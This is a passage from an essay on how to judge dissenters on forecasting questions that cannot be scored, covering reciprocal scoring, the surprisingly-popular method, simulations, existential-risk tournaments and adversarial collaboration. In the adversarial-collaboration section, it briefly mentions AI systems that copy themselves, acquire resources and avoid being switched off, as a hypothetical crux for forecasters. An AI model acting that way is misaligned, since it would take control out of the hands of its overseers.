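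The second study did use two teams, each with about a dozen experienced forecasters. In August 2020 they estimated how many Americans would die of Covid under various policies. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83, which Karger and colleagues take as a sign that the method gives stable results. But the teams also forecast deaths if nothing changed, which anyone can check. Their median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, and the typical forecaster saw only a 5% chance of more than 300,000. By the end of September that year, nearly 317,000 had died. Two teams can clearly agree and both be badly wrong, though their estimates of each policy's effect could still be good.

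The incentive is worse for a dissenter. Suppose our Greenland analyst, whose research points to 70% but who would bet at 40%, expects the other team's median to be 25%. If she cares only about the prize, she should report 25%. In the paper's model, forecasters also care about the truth, and if she cared equally about both, she would report 32.5%. Either way, nobody learns that her research points to 70%.

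Some participants did behave like this. After the Covid study, 7 of the 19 who completed a survey admitted that they had sometimes given answers that differed from their exact beliefs, by about 15% on average. Seven said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Three gave the reason that they might have information the other team lacked.

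Karger and colleagues think large teams would solve the problem of private information. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, there is a 99.5% chance that somebody on the other team will find it. But on average only five of the 50 would find it, and they would hardly move the team's median unless they persuaded their colleagues.

A variant that treats dissent better comes from research on China policy, in which Scoblic and others identified four schools of thought. They argued that the best forecasters would be those who could predict what each school would say. Forecasters then still have to understand a minority school, although the method can't show which school is right.

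### Answers that are more popular than expected

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a method that can favour a minority's answer. The organiser asks everyone for an answer and for a prediction of how other people will answer, then chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people wrongly say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect to be outnumbered. "No" therefore gets more votes than predicted, and the method correctly chooses it.

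A dissenter can reasonably expect to be wrong. Suppose analysts disagree about whether a country has a secret weapons programme, and they know that 10% of similar countries have one. If there is a programme, 40% of analysts will find suspicious evidence. If there isn't, 10% still will. An analyst who finds suspicious evidence should therefore put the chance of a programme at only about 31%.

If the country does have a programme and every analyst reports the likelier answer, they all say no and the group learns nothing. But if each reports what her own evidence suggests, 40% say yes. On average they would have predicted that about 15% would, so yes is the surprisingly popular answer, and the group correctly concludes that there is a programme even though every member thought it unlikely.

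Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of paintings. It made 21% fewer errors than majority voting overall, 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. Professionals who priced paintings were too reluctant to value a painting above $30,000. The method corrected this by accepting the higher price when only about a quarter of them voted for it.

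A related scheme, the Bayesian truth serum, discourages people from lying to help their side. It scores their predictions of the vote for accuracy and their answers by the logarithm of the actual vote share divided by the predicted share. In the weapons example, analysts who said yes would get about +1.0 for their answers and those who said no about −0.35. The scheme therefore rewards dissenters when their view turns out to be more common than predicted.

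Prelec and colleagues say the method can handle counterfactual questions in public policy, history and law, but they tested it only on questions with known answers. They also warn that it can only find the answer that best fits the evidence people have. Political rumours could therefore lead it to a wrong answer. Suppose that 15% of voters believe a false story that an election was rigged and expect 30% of voters to believe it, while the other 85% have hardly heard the story and expect 5% to believe it. The average prediction is 8.75%, so the false story is more popular than predicted and the method would choose it.

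### Rerunning a simulated world

Counterfactual forecasts can be scored if they are about a simulated world. An organiser could run a strategy game with countries, armies and trade, show forecasters how it went, and ask what would have happened if one country had chosen a different leader. They can then change the leader, rerun the game a thousand times and count how often each outcome occurs. IARPA, the agency behind the earlier forecasting tournaments, took this approach in its FOCUS programme. Karger and colleagues say that superforecasters were surprisingly well calibrated at predicting outcomes in simulations of complex social systems.

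With a simulation, a group again has everything it needs to judge a dissenter. If four analysts say war would have followed in 20% of reruns, a fifth says 50%, and the true figure is 38%, the group can see that the fifth analyst improved its mean by raising it from 20% to 26%. Over many such questions, it could learn how much weight to give her.

The designers of a political simulation have to build a theory of politics into its rules. If nuclear weapons always deter attacks in the game, an analyst who thinks deterrence is fragile will score poorly even if she is right about the real world. A simulation can test whether people reason well about a system whose rules they have learned, but it is less useful for testing dissenters who dispute those rules, as many political dissenters do.

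Tetlock has suggested a similar approach for real events. Before the invasion of Iraq, some forecasters could have predicted what would happen if the United States invaded, and others what would happen if it didn't. If forecasters had foreseen the sectarian conflict that followed, it would be reasonable to put more trust in their account of what would have happened without an invasion. In the same discussion, the political scientist Robert Axelrod warned that this works only if the two forecasts need the same kind of knowledge. Someone who can predict Iraqi politics may be bad at predicting what Washington will do.

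### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored 5-, 10- and 25-year forecasts that experts and generalists made in 1988 and 1997. The forecasts were about which countries would have nuclear weapons and where national borders would lie, both of which change slowly.

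Specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at forecasting changes to borders. Accuracy fell as forecasts looked further ahead, and it fell faster on topics where expertise had not helped at short range. So experts can know something useful about the distant future on at least some subjects, which gives a dissenter some reason to defer to them. However, Tetlock and colleagues say that the samples were small, the measures of expertise inadequate and the forecasters rushed.

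The forecasts were also rescored as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired a bomb before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Even when a forecast can be scored, its score therefore depends partly on luck, because a specialist who appears to have overestimated a risk may have judged it correctly although the event didn't happen.

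In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as nuclear war and pandemics forecast much more extreme events. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the tournament rewarded participants for accuracy and for writing explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. This gives dissenters a good incentive, since their reasons can earn a reward even if their forecasts are poor. In 80,000 Hours' *What superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, said the experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the superforecasters put it at 1%.

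The organisers could not score those forecasts, but they also asked participants to predict one another's. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports the extinction risk given by the best and worst fifths at this task:

| | Best at predicting others | Worst at predicting others |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

The paper suggests that people who understood their opponents' arguments best saw less risk. But you would expect this pattern even if they understood none of those arguments. If most people give low figures, and everyone assumes that others think much as they do, people with low figures will predict the others' answers well and people with high figures won't. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, recommends measuring forecasters by how well they predict each other's forecasts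 on questions that are hard to score. Used as a test of who is right, this would penalise dissenters who don't know how unusual their views are, but a dissenter like Sumner, who knows exactly what his colleagues think, could get a perfect score.

### Short-term indicators

Tetlock mainly proposes breaking a large question into small ones that will soon have answers. Nobody can score the claim that China is becoming unstable, but analysts can forecast whether there will be food riots in a southern Chinese city this year. If a dissenter is right that the country is more fragile than her colleagues think, she should do better than they do on a cluster of such questions.

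The tournament tried to link near and distant forecasts in this way. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared people's scores on them with their views on long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Experts gave a higher probability than superforecasters to the rapid progress in artificial intelligence that took place (an average of 25%, compared with 10%), but they were less accurate on carbon capture and the cost of green hydrogen. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's.

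These scores therefore couldn't show whose view of extinction to believe, perhaps because many of the questions concerned climate technology or AI benchmarks, which provide little evidence about whether humanity would survive a nuclear war. An indicator helps to judge a dissenter only if her theory and the consensus predict different results, and somebody has to establish that before the results come in.

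### Asking opponents what would change their minds

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to write down each side's argument and find questions whose answers would change their views. In a project that Karger described to 80,000 Hours, 22 people discussed whether AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 25% and the sceptical group at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project, and Karger thinks they came to understand one another's arguments.

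The worried group and the sceptics hardly changed their estimates of the risk. The best question they could find that would be answered by 2030 would narrow the 25-point gap between them by only about one point on average. The worried group's estimate would change most depending on whether an independent body found that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Such a finding would also raise the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but they thought it had only about a 1% chance of happening.

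The exercise was still useful because it showed that much of the two groups' disagreement was about timing. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically important work by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 40%, and the sceptics at 30%. Before the project, an outsider who heard their forecasts of 25% and 0.1% could easily have concluded that the sceptics thought AI was harmless.

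Dissenters get better treatment here than under reciprocal scoring, because both camps take part as equals and nobody gains by imitating the other. The dissenter also has to say in advance what would count against her, which makes a failure harder to explain away. Tetlock and colleagues go further and want rival schools to stake their reputations on agreed questions and keep a public scorecard of whether each school honours the results.

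### Whether dissent matters more without scores

One might reply that this makes dissent more important. Events will eventually correct a mistaken consensus about missile numbers or election results even if nobody objects, but only people who argue with a consensus about Reagan or Gore can correct it. A reader of Overcoming Bias made a similar case against pressing people to bet on their opinions. He thought the pressure would make them more conformist, and that an idea everyone else rejects is usually more valuable than one most people already accept.

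Caplan takes the opposite view in *The Silence of the Bets*, on his blog Bet On It, where he argues that bets are a very good way to find out what people really think and who is right. AN, the reader who distrusted economists, would listen only to people who make falsifiable predictions, and would grade them on the results. A dissenter on an unscorable question can't lose a bet or get a bad grade, so she can be wrong for her whole career without suffering for it, and may even prosper if an audience likes her conclusion.

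Both sides have a point. Without scores, dissent may be the only thing that can correct a consensus, but nothing corrects the dissenters either. Either could be wrong for decades, so adding the dissenters' opinions to the average wouldn't necessarily improve it. But AN's rule is too strict. If everyone followed it, nobody would study what caused the end of the Cold War, and governments would go on acting on whatever they already believed about it.

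A dissenter's reasons are still useful on these questions, as they were when an analyst found that an army hadn't paid its soldiers. Colleagues can't score a historian's claim that there is a 70% chance Gore would have invaded Iraq as president, but they can check what Gore said about Iraq, what his advisers wanted, and what the Clinton administration's policy committed him to.
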